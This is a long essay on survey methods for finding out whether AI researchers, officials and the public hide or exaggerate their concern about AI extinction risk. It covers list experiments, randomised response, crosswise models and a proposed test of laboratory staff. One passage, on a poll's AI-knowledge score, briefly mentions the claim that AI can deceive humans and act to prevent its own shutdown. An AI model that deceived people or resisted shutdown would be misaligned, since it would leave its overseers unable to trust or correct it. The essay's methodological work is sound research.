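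Seeing other people's answers may have helped the experts correct mistakes, or it may have led some of them to follow the majority. Their first answers are probably better evidence of what they privately believed, because the experts gave them before seeing anyone else's. The data are public, so other researchers can check how much the answers changed between rounds.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, who spoke under their own names. According to SMARTmania, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked there and at OpenAI, put it at about 50%. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade also became a headline in the Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

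These named estimates are at least as high as the anonymous median, which counts against widespread concealment. But Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and Palisade admits that the group isn't representative. The interviews show that some employees are willing to voice great concern in public, but not how many of their colleagues are keeping quiet.

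### Measuring concealment directly

None of these surveys measured concealment among AI researchers directly, and there doesn't seem to be a well-known study that has.

The simplest way to measure how much AI researchers hide their concern would be to ask a random half of a sample for answers that will be published with their names and the other half for anonymous answers. With as many respondents as AI Impacts had in 2023, a difference of about 4 percentage points in the share who put the risk at 5% or more would be larger than chance would normally produce. The main difficulty is that people may refuse to answer once they learn that their names will appear, so the survey team would have to assign people to groups before inviting them and report how many in each group dropped out. Far more refusals in the named group would also suggest that people were reluctant to state their views in public.

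AI Impacts could also help others compare researchers' survey answers with their public statements. Hundreds of people, including Nanda, let it thank them publicly for taking part in 2023. If it kept a record of which answers came from this group, it could publish their combined results without revealing anyone's answer. Other researchers could then collect what the same people said publicly at about that time. If 50% had put the risk of extinction at 5% or more in the survey, but most of those who discussed it in public had called it negligible, that would be good evidence of concealment. The comparison would cover only some of the group, though, because many will have said nothing in public about extinction.

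## Testing polls of the public

Most people who answer a poll about AI have little reason to hide what they think. A retired teacher who ticks "very concerned" in an online poll won't alert a foreign government to the power of AI, annoy an employer or move a share price.

She may still have smaller reasons to misreport. Some people don't want to seem ignorant about technology, or easily frightened by it. A Republican who has heard Donald Trump dismiss warnings about AI may feel disloyal admitting he is worried, and a Democrat may feel disloyal admitting she isn't. Other people say they are worried when they aren't, because a pollster who has just asked them about bioweapons seems to expect it. Blair and colleagues found that such pressures typically shift polls on other sensitive topics by less than 10 points. Larger distortions are more likely to come from the questions and the sample.

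### Errors that cancel

Suppose 600 out of 1,000 people are concerned about AI. A tenth of them hide it, so 540 say they are concerned. A fifth of the other 400 pretend to be concerned, which adds 80. The poll result is 62%, only two points too high, although 140 people gave false answers.

The same poll would be worse at measuring change. If 800 people were concerned, and people hid and pretended at the same rates, the poll would show 76%, so a 20-point rise in concern would look like 14 points. If worry became fashionable and two fifths of the unconcerned pretended to be concerned, the original 62% would rise to 70% without anyone changing their mind.

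### Three polls and what to check in them

*American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025) is a questionnaire that Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, put to its standing panel of American adults. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the results of its main question for every round since 2021. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which studies public opinion on AI regulation, published its questions in *AI Toplines* (2026) and its interpretation in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

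| Poll | What people had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | Whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited or more concerned | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 (2,000 adults) | How companies should develop superhuman AI, if at all | 64% "not bought in", 16% "ambiguous", 16% "bought in" |
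| AIPI, June 2026 (1,007 likely voters) | Whether they agree that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it | 84% agree, 7% disagree |
| AIPI, same poll | Whether they are "more excited about growth in artificial intelligence or more concerned about the risks" | 56% concerned, 18% excited, 19% neutral |

People are more likely to shade their answers when an interviewer asks the questions. In Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the polling company Ipsos says that answering alone online "minimizes social desirability bias". Ipsos sells online polling, but the claim is plausible. All three polls were conducted online, though Pew's also had a telephone version.

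The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, in which 33% saw a high risk of extinction, used Ipsos' online panel. Quinnipiac University Poll, which found 73% concerned about human survival, mentions answers that people "volunteer", so interviewers probably asked its questions. Talking to an interviewer could have raised the 73% figure if people wanted to agree, or lowered it if they didn't want to sound alarmist. A pollster could test this by randomly assigning people to answer either an interviewer or a web survey, but would need about 1,500 people in each group to detect a five-point difference reliably.

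The degree of concern people reported explains the 40-point gap better. Only 38% told Quinnipiac's pollsters they were "very concerned", close to the 33% who saw a "high risk". Another 35% said they were only "somewhat concerned".

The way pollsters recruit people can also change the results. AIPI used opt-in web panels and found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 or over. Polls in the autumn found the opposite. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 or over, according to The Pulse of NH. An AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), also found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60.

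Young people may have become more worried over the summer, or may interpret a question that mentions "risks" differently from one that mentions "society". Careless respondents could also have produced AIPI's pattern. Two of the six answer options counted as concern, so people who clicked at random would pull the figure towards a third. AIPI gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks, which should have reduced this problem.

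### Agreement and alternatives

Some people will agree with almost any statement, out of politeness or to finish sooner. Between 82% and 86% of AIPI's respondents agreed with each of three statements about controlling AI, including "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems". Support for federal oversight, which AIPI measured without agree-disagree statements, ranged from 59% to 78%. The two sets of questions also differed in content, so the format may not explain the gap. The statement about losing control also combines two claims, so a voter who doubts that the risk is serious but wants Congress to look into it has no good answer.

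AIPI could have measured this effect by giving a random half of its sample the opposite statement, that there is no serious risk of losing control. If 84% of one half agreed with the original statement and 30% of the other half agreed with its opposite, at least 14% of people would agree with both.

A balanced question avoids the problem. *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), in Komsomolskaya Pravda, describes a November 2026 poll that asked 1,800 Russians whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. The article says more than 60% called them justified, but its breakdown adds up to 59%, with 31% calling them exaggerated. The 59% is 25 points below AIPI's result, though Russians and American voters may also have different views.

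The alternative that pollsters offer can matter even more. When AIPI's respondents had to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful AI, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, only 21% chose the same ban. A voter who likes safety measures best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban in the first case and reject it in the second, without lying or changing their mind. But a campaigner who quoted only the first figure would mislead people about how many want a ban.

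The newest polls on the pace of AI have the same weakness. The AP-NORC poll, published on 8 October, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Eight days earlier, Quinnipiac had offered four options, and 77% chose slowing down or stopping until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. The option to stop included a reason, which may have made it more attractive.

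Pollsters also get different results when they ask about different kinds of AI. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI*, points out that Americans were almost evenly split in 2025 when Ipsos asked whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found five times as many people concerned as excited. Even the word "concerned" can mislead, because one item in Pew's 2025 questionnaire measured concern that people would miss opportunities by being too reluctant to use AI. Someone extremely concerned about that would presumably want more AI.

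### What people read first

Earlier questions can influence later answers. AIPI's voters had answered 13 questions about AI policy and its risks before they said whether they were excited or concerned. Pew's panel answered a similar question near the start of the 2025 questionnaire. If the earlier questions had frightened AIPI's voters, its result should be more lopsided than Pew's, but it was less so. In June 2026, Pew found that 52% of people were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of nearly six to one, while AIPI found about three to one. The two questions offered different middle options, so an order effect could still exist, but it doesn't seem to have dominated AIPI's result.

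Bryson Gillette's respondents read a long description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They read that such systems might arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI, and that proponents promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. The description is reasonably balanced, and people need some explanation of an unfamiliar idea. But the answers are better evidence of what Americans would think after reading it than of what they already thought.

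The label "not bought in" also combines two groups with very different views, the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and the approximately one-third of adults who would allow it once developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. The second group could be enthusiastic about safe superhuman AI.

In the same poll, 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and nearly a quarter called it a bad one. Some of those who called it a bad reason may have meant that extinction won't happen, and others may have misread the scale. The share calling a risk a good reason ranged only from 61% to 66% across the six risks listed, so many people may have been expressing a general attitude to AI without judging each risk separately.

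In Bryson Gillette's poll, people who scored higher on knowledge of AI were more worried about it. Among high scorers, 79% called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But the score partly measured whether people believed alarming things about AI, because they could raise it by answering that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown.

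### No opinion, sponsors and priorities

People with no opinion may make one up if a poll doesn't let them say they have none. In June 2026, Pew asked about excitement and concern without offering a "not sure" option, and 1% gave no answer. When a question about AI's effect on jobs offered that option, 14% chose it. The missing option may not explain the whole difference, because predicting employment over 20 years is harder than reporting a feeling. Still, only about 2% didn't answer Quinnipiac's question about human survival, and it is hard to believe that everyone else had a settled view.

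A sponsor mainly affects which questions pollsters ask and how they present the answers, since respondents often don't know who is paying. AIPI's report says that every oversight measure it tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but another of its charts shows 61% of Republicans preferring government-led safety standards and 49% supporting shared standards with other countries. In 2023 AIPI paid the pollster YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results were similar. This suggests that AIPI's panel didn't distort the results, but it doesn't rule out slanted wording, because YouGov asked the same questions.

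But polls without an advocacy sponsor also find support for regulation. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. By coincidence, AIPI also found that 65% of voters preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones.

Pollsters should also ask people to weigh AI against other problems, because people can call every problem important when they don't have to choose. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritise both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. The poll can't show which they would keep if they had to give one up.

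Rankings of fears can exaggerate small differences. In Chapman University's survey, AI's threat to the political process came third with 51.9%, just ahead of the 51.8% who feared that someone they loved would become seriously ill, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. AI's effect on the economy came seventh with 49.7%. The survey had 1,221 respondents, so chance alone could have changed the order. AI entered the top ten for the first time, as the headline reports, but this was also the first time the survey had included specific questions about AI.

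A ranking also can't include a fear that nobody asked about. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2024) covered seven concerns about AI, including bias, impersonation and job losses, but not extinction. The nearest question was how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" within 20 years. The list of concerns is therefore not evidence that Americans hardly worry about extinction.

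### Sincere opinions shaped by concealment

Even when a poll records people's opinions accurately, those opinions can be shaped by what their leaders chose to hide. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that most people don't have a fully formed opinion before a pollster asks for one. They hear messages from politicians and other elites, reject some that clash with their loyalties, and base their answers on whatever comes to mind.

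Suppose people have heard ten messages about AI, seven reassuring and three alarming, and each person answers a poll according to the one they happen to remember. The poll would find 30% concerned. Suppose also that six of the ten would have been alarming if leaders had spoken frankly. The poll would then have found 60%. A survey method that hid each person's answer would still find 30%, because only the leaders concealed anything. Zaller's theory also explains how the wording and order of questions can change a result without anyone lying. For example, a question about bioweapons reminds people of the alarming messages.

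The gap between the parties in 2026 is consistent with people following their leaders. In June, 40% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told AIPI they were "mostly concerned", a gap of 12 points. In September, when Trump was dismissing the warnings, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points. But the wording and samples differed, so these polls don't measure Trump's influence. A pollster would have needed to ask the same question before and after he spoke.

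Leaders can only shape the views of people who listen to them. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 67% of people in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Reassurance from AI company leaders or Trump may therefore have little effect outside a loyal minority.

### Experiments with alarming headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments, with 10,800 people in the US and Britain, that tested how messages change people's views. Some participants read five news headlines about AI threatening humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

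In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third experiment, the rise was 0.25, equivalent to one person in four moving up by a point. On a ten-point scale in the same experiment, the rise was 0.31, which could have been chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they tested.

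Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as critics such as Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, have argued. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, which was almost statistically significant after the same correction. In the third, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. They found no consistent sign of distraction, and people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones even after reading about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that talk of extinction could still divert funding or regulators' attention.

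These experiments show that a few minutes of reading can slightly change what people say about AI. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected, and the effect may have faded by the next day. The headlines also didn't come from a leader whom participants already trusted or disliked, so the experiments don't show how much a president could change opinion by repeating a message for months. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about extinction were the least compelling to their respondents. The results here are compatible with that finding, because a headline can make a catastrophe seem more possible without making people want to sign a petition.

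### What people think others think

Few researchers seem to have asked people to guess what others think about losing control of AI, which is a way to look for pluralistic ignorance. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, most of them surveys, and found that AI with human-level general abilities was almost absent from them.

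The closest research is about concern for future generations. Fiore Law and Syropoulos (2025), in *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations*, found that Americans underestimate how much other people care about future generations. Fiore Law and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and increasing Americans' actual and perceived support for initiatives protecting future*, count advanced AI among the threats to those generations. But someone can care about future generations without being afraid of AI.

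Researchers have measured the gap much more thoroughly for climate change. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, surveyed 6,119 Americans. Between 66% and 80% supported major climate policies, but people underestimated that support by nearly half and thought supporters were a minority. Andre and colleagues reported in 2024 that people around the world make the same mistake. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* found that people in 11 countries also underestimate how many others believe humans are causing climate change.

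Some of this gap may come from how people guess percentages. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* reports a 2026 study by Tiede and colleagues in which people overestimated small percentages and underestimated large ones. People who are unsure tend to guess near the middle, which can look like pluralistic ignorance when most people hold a view. This tendency can't easily explain Sparkman and colleagues' result, because a pull towards 50% should still leave the average guess above 50%. It could if uninformed guesses were pulled towards a lower number, such as 30% or 40%.

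For AI, pollsters could separate the two explanations by asking people to guess the results of both the Quinnipiac and ABC questions. If people guess halfway between the truth and 50%, they will put the 73% result at about 62%, which is too low, and the 33% result at about 42%, which is too high. If they underestimate how worried others are, both guesses should be too low, say 50% and 20%.

The question asking people to guess others' views has to use the same wording as the question about their own. If a pollster asked only how many Americans are "worried about extinction" and the average guess was 50%, people would seem to underestimate concern by 23 points compared with the Quinnipiac result and overestimate it by 17 points compared with the ABC result.

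## Asking indirectly: list experiments and related methods

People have much less reason to conceal or exaggerate their concern if a survey can't reveal who holds which view. Several methods offer this protection, but nobody seems to have published a study that uses them to measure concern about AI risk.

The closest studies are about whether people use AI. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) studied Vietnamese undergraduates who cheat with chatbots. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked 2,500 people on a paid survey site whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study there. These studies are a poor guide to how many people hide concern about AI, because a student who admits to cheating risks punishment and most people who say they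 fear AI don't.

### How a list experiment works

In a list experiment, a pollster randomly divides people into two groups. The control group sees four neutral statements and reports how many it agrees with, but not which ones:

- Governments should spend more on space exploration.
- Governments should spend less on space exploration.
- Most new cars will be electric by 2040.
- People will be living on Mars by 2040.

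The treatment group sees these four and one more, with the order shuffled:

- AI could cause human extinction this century.

Suppose people in the control group agree with 1.90 statements on average and people in the treatment group with 2.35. Because the groups were formed by chance, they should agree with about the same number of neutral statements, so the difference must come from the statement about AI. The estimated share of people who agree with it is

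mean count in the treatment group − mean count in the control group = 2.35 − 1.90 = 0.45, or 45%

If a third random group answers the same statement directly and 35% agree, the direct question understates concern by 10 points. This is a net figure, so if some people exaggerate their concern, more than 10% may be hiding theirs.

With 1,000 people in each of the three groups, and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the margin of error on that gap is

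1.96 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000 + 0.35 × 0.65/1,000) ≈ 0.09

The true gap could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 19 points, so a poll of 3,000 people would barely be enough to show that anyone was hiding their views.

The method is too imprecise for small elite groups. If the Institute for Security and Technology had split its 111 national security professionals between two lists, the margin of error on the list estimate alone would have been about 37 percentage points. A result of 45% would have been consistent with a true share anywhere from 8% to 82%.

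### What the method assumes

The subtraction works only if the statement about AI doesn't change how people answer the other four, an assumption known as "no design effect". If reading about extinction made 5% of the treatment group stop agreeing with the statement about Mars, the estimate would be 5 points too low. The method also assumes "no liars", meaning that people count the sensitive statement if they agree with it and leave it out if they don't.

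People have a reason to break this second rule when their count would reveal their opinion. Someone who agrees with all five statements must report 5, which shows that she thinks AI could cause extinction, so she may say 4. This is the ceiling problem. The floor problem affects people who exaggerate. A campaigner who agrees with none of the statements must report 0, which shows that he doesn't believe his own warnings. The two statements about space spending help with both problems, because hardly anyone agrees with both and most people agree with one.

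Opposed statements also make the counts vary less, which makes the estimate more precise. Suppose 45% of people want more spending on space, 40% want less, 80% expect electric cars and 25% expect people on Mars, and the answers are otherwise unrelated. The margin of error on the gap then falls from 9 points to about 7. But the counts still have to vary somewhat, because if everyone were known to agree with exactly two neutral statements, a count of 3 would reveal the answer about AI.

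A double list experiment gives a more precise estimate from the same number of people. Everyone sees two lists with different neutral statements, and researchers randomly choose which list also includes the sensitive one. Blair and colleagues report that this halves the variance, but the margin of error for 111 officials would still be about 26 points.

Careless answers can make it look as if people are hiding something when they aren't. Suppose only 10% of people think AI could cause extinction, and a fifth of the sample picks a number at random. The guessers average 2 on a list of four and 2.5 on a list of five, so the estimate becomes

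0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18

Fewer people would guess on a simple yes-or-no question, so its result would be closer to 10%, and the pollster might conclude that up to 8% of people were hiding their concern.

A placebo statement can detect guessing. Another group sees a fifth statement that nobody believes, such as "The Sun rises in the West". If this group's average count is 0.10 higher than the control group's, about 20% of people are guessing. *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) used this statement in a list experiment on language models rather than people.

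### When a direct question is better

A direct question may be biased, but it is much more precise than a list experiment. Blair and colleagues calculate that, under typical conditions, a list experiment has about 14 times the variance of a direct question, so a pollster would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

The total error of a survey combines its bias with its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance:

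typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

With 1,000 people in total, a list experiment has a standard error of about 5.8 points. A direct question has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so even with a bias of 4 points, its typical error is 4.3 and it is likely to come closer to the truth. According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, the list experiment is better only if the direct question's bias exceeds 5.6 points with 1,000 people, or 3.9 points with 2,000.

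Showing that people misreport takes even more respondents. A study of 1,000 people has an 80% chance of detecting the bias only if it exceeds 16 percentage points. Of the 264 list experiments in the collection, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate. Only 59 were large enough both to improve on a direct question and to detect bias reliably.

One of the studies asked Kenyans about vote buying in the 2007 election. The published counts imply that about 20% had received money from a party or politician and about 23% had voted for one because of such money. The true second figure can't be higher than the first, since only people who received money could be swayed by it, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points, which could explain the difference. When asked directly, people reported receiving money about as often, but were much less willing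 to admit that it had influenced their vote. The AI equivalent might be an employee who admits that the technology is dangerous but not that she thinks her own company should stop.

The size of the bias depends heavily on the topic. Where researchers had expected people to underreport something, direct questions gave estimates averaging 3.5 percentage points lower than list experiments, and where they had expected overreporting, 12 points higher. People underreported vote buying by 8.4 points. Blair and colleagues were surprised to find no clear bias in questions about prejudice based on race, religion or sexual orientation.

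Questions about AI in an anonymous poll are probably more like the questions on prejudice, where people who answer honestly mainly risk embarrassment, than the questions about dictators. If the bias were 4 points, a pollster using three equal groups would need about 33,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. For most polls of the public, it makes more sense to spend the money on better wording and a better sample.

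However, a small gap between the two methods doesn't prove that people are honest, because those who don't trust the list to protect them may tell the same lie in both formats. On a cautious reading of their results, Blair and colleagues say, average biases of 10 or 15 points are unlikely on most topics.

### Randomised response

Randomised response protects people by adding chance to their answers. Each person privately rolls a die before answering whether AI could cause human extinction this century. Anyone who rolls a 1 must say yes, anyone who rolls a 6 must say no, and everyone else answers truthfully. If π is the share of people who agree,

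share saying yes = 1/6 + (2/3) × π

If 40% say yes, then π = (0.40 − 0.167) / 0.667 = 0.35, so 35% agree.

This method protects people only partially. An employer who saw a yes would know that the die might have forced it, but should still raise their estimate of the chance that the employee agrees from 35% to 73%. A pollster could protect people better by forcing more of the answers, but the survey's estimate would be less precise.

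With 111 officials, the margin of error would be about 14 points, compared with 37 for a list experiment. But the method depends on people following an instruction that some dislike. Someone unworried about AI who rolls a 1 has to say that AI could cause extinction. If a fifth of the people who rolled a 1 said no instead, the share saying yes would fall to about 37%, and the estimate would fall from 35% to 30%.

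### The crosswise model

The crosswise model avoids forced answers. People see the statement about AI beside a harmless one whose frequency the pollster already knows, such as "My mother was born in January, February or March". They say only whether their answers to the two are the same or different. If p is the share for whom the harmless statement is true,

share saying "same" = π × p + (1 − π) × (1 − p)

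which gives

π = (share saying "same" + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.25 and 60% say "same", then π = (0.60 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.50 − 1) = 0.30, so 30% agree. Neither "same" nor "different" is obviously the safe answer, which makes it harder to lie by reflex. The harmless statement can't have a frequency of exactly 50%, because the answers would then contain no information about people's views on AI.

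People who answer at random pull the result towards 50%. If the true share is 5% and a fifth of people answer at random, the formula gives 14%. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020) and *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) correct for this. Researchers can measure random answering by adding a statement whose answer is known. If no respondent has been to the Moon, 75% should say "same" when "I have been to the Moon" is paired with the statement about mothers' birthdays. If only 70% do, about a fifth of people are answering at random.

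### What happens when researchers can check

A confusing question can produce false admissions, so a higher estimate is not necessarily a more honest one, though researchers often assume it is. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on studies that compare each person's answer with a record of what they did. It finds strong evidence that people misreport. Among Ugandan firms that evaded tax, 85% denied it when asked directly.

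The indirect methods often did no better than direct questions. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that checked list experiments against individual records, and the lists were less accurate in both. In Uganda, about 18% of the firms identified as tax evaders by the list method weren't evaders, compared with 5% of those identified by a direct question. In a study of voter turnout, people apparently gave a plausible number without counting the items on the list.

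Randomised response has a similar record. One meta-analysis found that it raised reports of stigmatised behaviour by an average of 11 points, but its accuracy varied widely where researchers could check the answers. People may also distrust such elaborate protection. In one set of experiments, more than 79% said they fully understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them anonymous.

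These checks covered behaviour like tax evasion and voting, which leaves records. Nobody has a record of what an AI researcher privately believes, so a higher figure from an indirect question might mean more honesty or more confusion. The placebo and Moon questions can help rule out confusion, but they can't show that people told the truth.

Bursztyn and colleagues recommend choosing a method based on what people are trying to protect. If people fear losing a job or facing charges, they need strong anonymity, and randomised response may suit those who understand it. If they fear being judged, a list experiment or a self-administered survey may be enough. None of these methods corrects for self-deception.

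Simpler changes can encourage honest answers without making the estimate less precise. Researchers have used secret ballots and played questions through headphones so that bystanders can't hear them. In a Norwegian experiment, 4.2% of people interviewed by telephone falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% of those who answered online. If a pollster worries mainly that people will hide their views from an interviewer, a web form is better than a list experiment.

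### Asking about other people

A pollster can also ask people about their peers, on the theory that they will attribute to others what they won't admit about themselves. Ling, Kale and Imas tried this in *Underreporting of AI use*, a survey of 338 university students. Imas reports in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that about 60% said they used AI themselves, but their answers about other students put the figure at almost 90%. KQED points out that the students may have been hiding their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both.

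Questions about AI risk would have the same problem. Under pluralistic ignorance, asking people about their colleagues could even produce a lower figure than asking them about themselves.

Bursztyn and colleagues describe a version that partly avoids this. One random group guesses how many people *would say* they agree with a statement, and another guesses how many *truly* agree. If one group of employees guesses that 20% of their colleagues would say that AI could cause extinction, and the other guesses that 45% truly think so, then employees believe that many of their colleagues hide their concern. They could be wrong, but the direction of the gap would still show whether they expect people to hide their concern or exaggerate it.

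### Endorsement experiments and hypothetical cases

Officials may refuse to roll a die or count statements about Mars. An endorsement experiment gives them the more familiar task of rating a policy. Half of them rate a proposal for mandatory safety tests, and the other half rate the same proposal but are also told that researchers who warn of human extinction support it. The estimate is the difference between the two average ratings.

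Suppose the average is 3.2 out of 5 without the endorsement and 3.6 with it. With 111 officials and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 0.37, so this difference would be just large enough to be statistically significant. It would suggest that officials respect such warnings more than they admit. But it wouldn't show how many of them fear extinction, because an official might share the researchers' fear and still find them irritating, or might think AI is harmless but value their advice on testing.

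Hypothetical cases can hide the sensitive part of a question among other details. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a study that described imaginary research papers to academics and randomly varied the results, the seniority of the researchers and other features. Even journal editors gave lower ratings to papers that found no significant effect, a preference they might have denied if asked directly.

Legislators could similarly rate imaginary AI bills that vary in cost, sponsor and the harm they are meant to prevent. If support rose as much when a bill was meant to prevent losing control of AI as when its cost was halved, that would be evidence that legislators are concerned about this risk, even if they never talk about it. But they might also be thinking about what their voters would like, so the bills should vary in popularity too.

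### Changing who sees the answer

The most direct test of concealment is to ask everyone the same question and randomly vary who will see the answer. The estimate is simply

share who agree anonymously − share who agree publicly

A positive result points to net concealment and a negative one to net exaggeration. This method suits elites better than a list experiment because it needs far fewer people. With 111 officials split into two groups, and shares of 45% and 35%, the margin of error on the gap would be about 18 percentage points. Measuring a gap of the same size with a list experiment and a direct question would require three groups, and the margin would be about 48 points.

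That is still too large to detect a gap of 10 points. But elites may face more pressure than the public, and this design could detect a gap of 25 points.

The result depends on whether people believe they are anonymous. Bursztyn and colleagues note that a promise of anonymity may not be credible, and that emphasizing it too much may convince people that a question is dangerous. Researchers can make the promise more believable by collecting less information, since one study Bursztyn and colleagues cite found that postcode, sex and date of birth were enough to identify 87% of Americans. Researchers can also use an anonymous petition, which shows how many people in each group signed but not who they were.

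### A test for laboratory staff

A university could use these methods to test whether staff at AI laboratories hide their concern. It would send everyone the same invitation, without involving their employers, and ask whether they think the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is above 7%. A threshold of 7% avoids 5% and 10%, round numbers that many people would choose as their estimate.

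After agreeing to take part, and before answering, each person would be randomly told one of four things:

- Nobody will be able to connect the answer to them.
- Named colleagues at their company will see it.
- The university will publish it with their name.
- A die will sometimes decide their answer, so that even the university can't know what they think.

With 400 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between anonymous and published answers would be about 7 percentage points. At the 15% response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, recruiting them would take about 10,700 invitations, which is feasible if the survey includes several large laboratories.

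The pattern across the first three groups would help to distinguish different kinds of misreporting:

| Anonymous | Seen by colleagues | Published | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 35% | Staff speak freely at work and hide their concern from the public |
| 50% | 35% | 35% | Staff hide their concern from colleagues too |
| 35% | 50% | 35% | Staff exaggerate to fit in at work |
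| 50% | 50% | 50% | Any concealment and exaggeration cancel out, or there is little of either |

The die group tests whether staff believe the promise of anonymity. If 50% agreed in the anonymous group but the formula for randomised response gave 65%, some staff probably didn't believe it. Laboratory staff are used to probability, so they should find the instructions easier to follow than most people would.

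The university would also have to count the people who stopped when they learned who would see their answer. Suppose each group has 400 people. In the anonymous group, 360 answer and 180 of them say the risk is above 7%. In the published group, 240 answer and 84 say so. The gap is 15 points among those who answered (50% versus 35%) and 24 points among everyone assigned to each group (45% versus 21%). The larger gap includes people who avoided the question, which is appropriate if they kept silent to hide their concern.

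But some people would refuse to put their name to any answer. To allow for this, the university could ask another group for named answers to a harmless question, such as whether AI chips will be cheaper next year. If 40% of them also refused, the refusals in the published group would be weak evidence of fear of discussing extinction, and the 15-point gap would be the better estimate.

The university should also find out what each company lets its staff say in public. It should report the results separately for companies with strict rules, because even unworried staff there may refuse to answer under their own names.

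## Checking records, money and conduct

Surveys work only if people answer honestly. Records, spending and conduct avoid this problem because they usually serve some other purpose, though that purpose can make them misleading too.

### What proof of concealment looks like

ExxonMobil's record on climate change is probably the best-documented case of a company hiding concern. In 2017 Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes of Harvard published an analysis of 187 company documents from 1977 to 2014. By their count, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12% of the company's paid "advertorials" in The New York Times did so, and 81% expressed doubt.

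In 2023 Supran, Oreskes and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf compared temperature projections that company scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Depending on the measure, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. So the company's scientists could predict warming fairly well while its advertisements called the science unsettled.

An Exxon scientist briefed the company's top managers on the greenhouse effect in 1977, which is evidence against poor coordination as the explanation for the mismatch between its scientists and its advertising. Critics objected that most of the early advertorials came from Mobil and most of the internal documents from Exxon, and that the two companies merged only in 1999. Supran and Oreskes later analysed the companies separately and concluded that each had misled the public.

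Donald Trump's statements about the coronavirus are better evidence of one person's intentions. On 7 February 2020 he told the journalist Bob Woodward, who was recording him, that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than a bad flu. Later that month he publicly compared it to flu and said it would disappear. On 19 March he told Woodward, "I wanted to always play it down", and said he didn't want to create a panic. He may have been presenting an earlier misjudgment as a strategy, but the February recording shows that he had already heard how dangerous the virus was.

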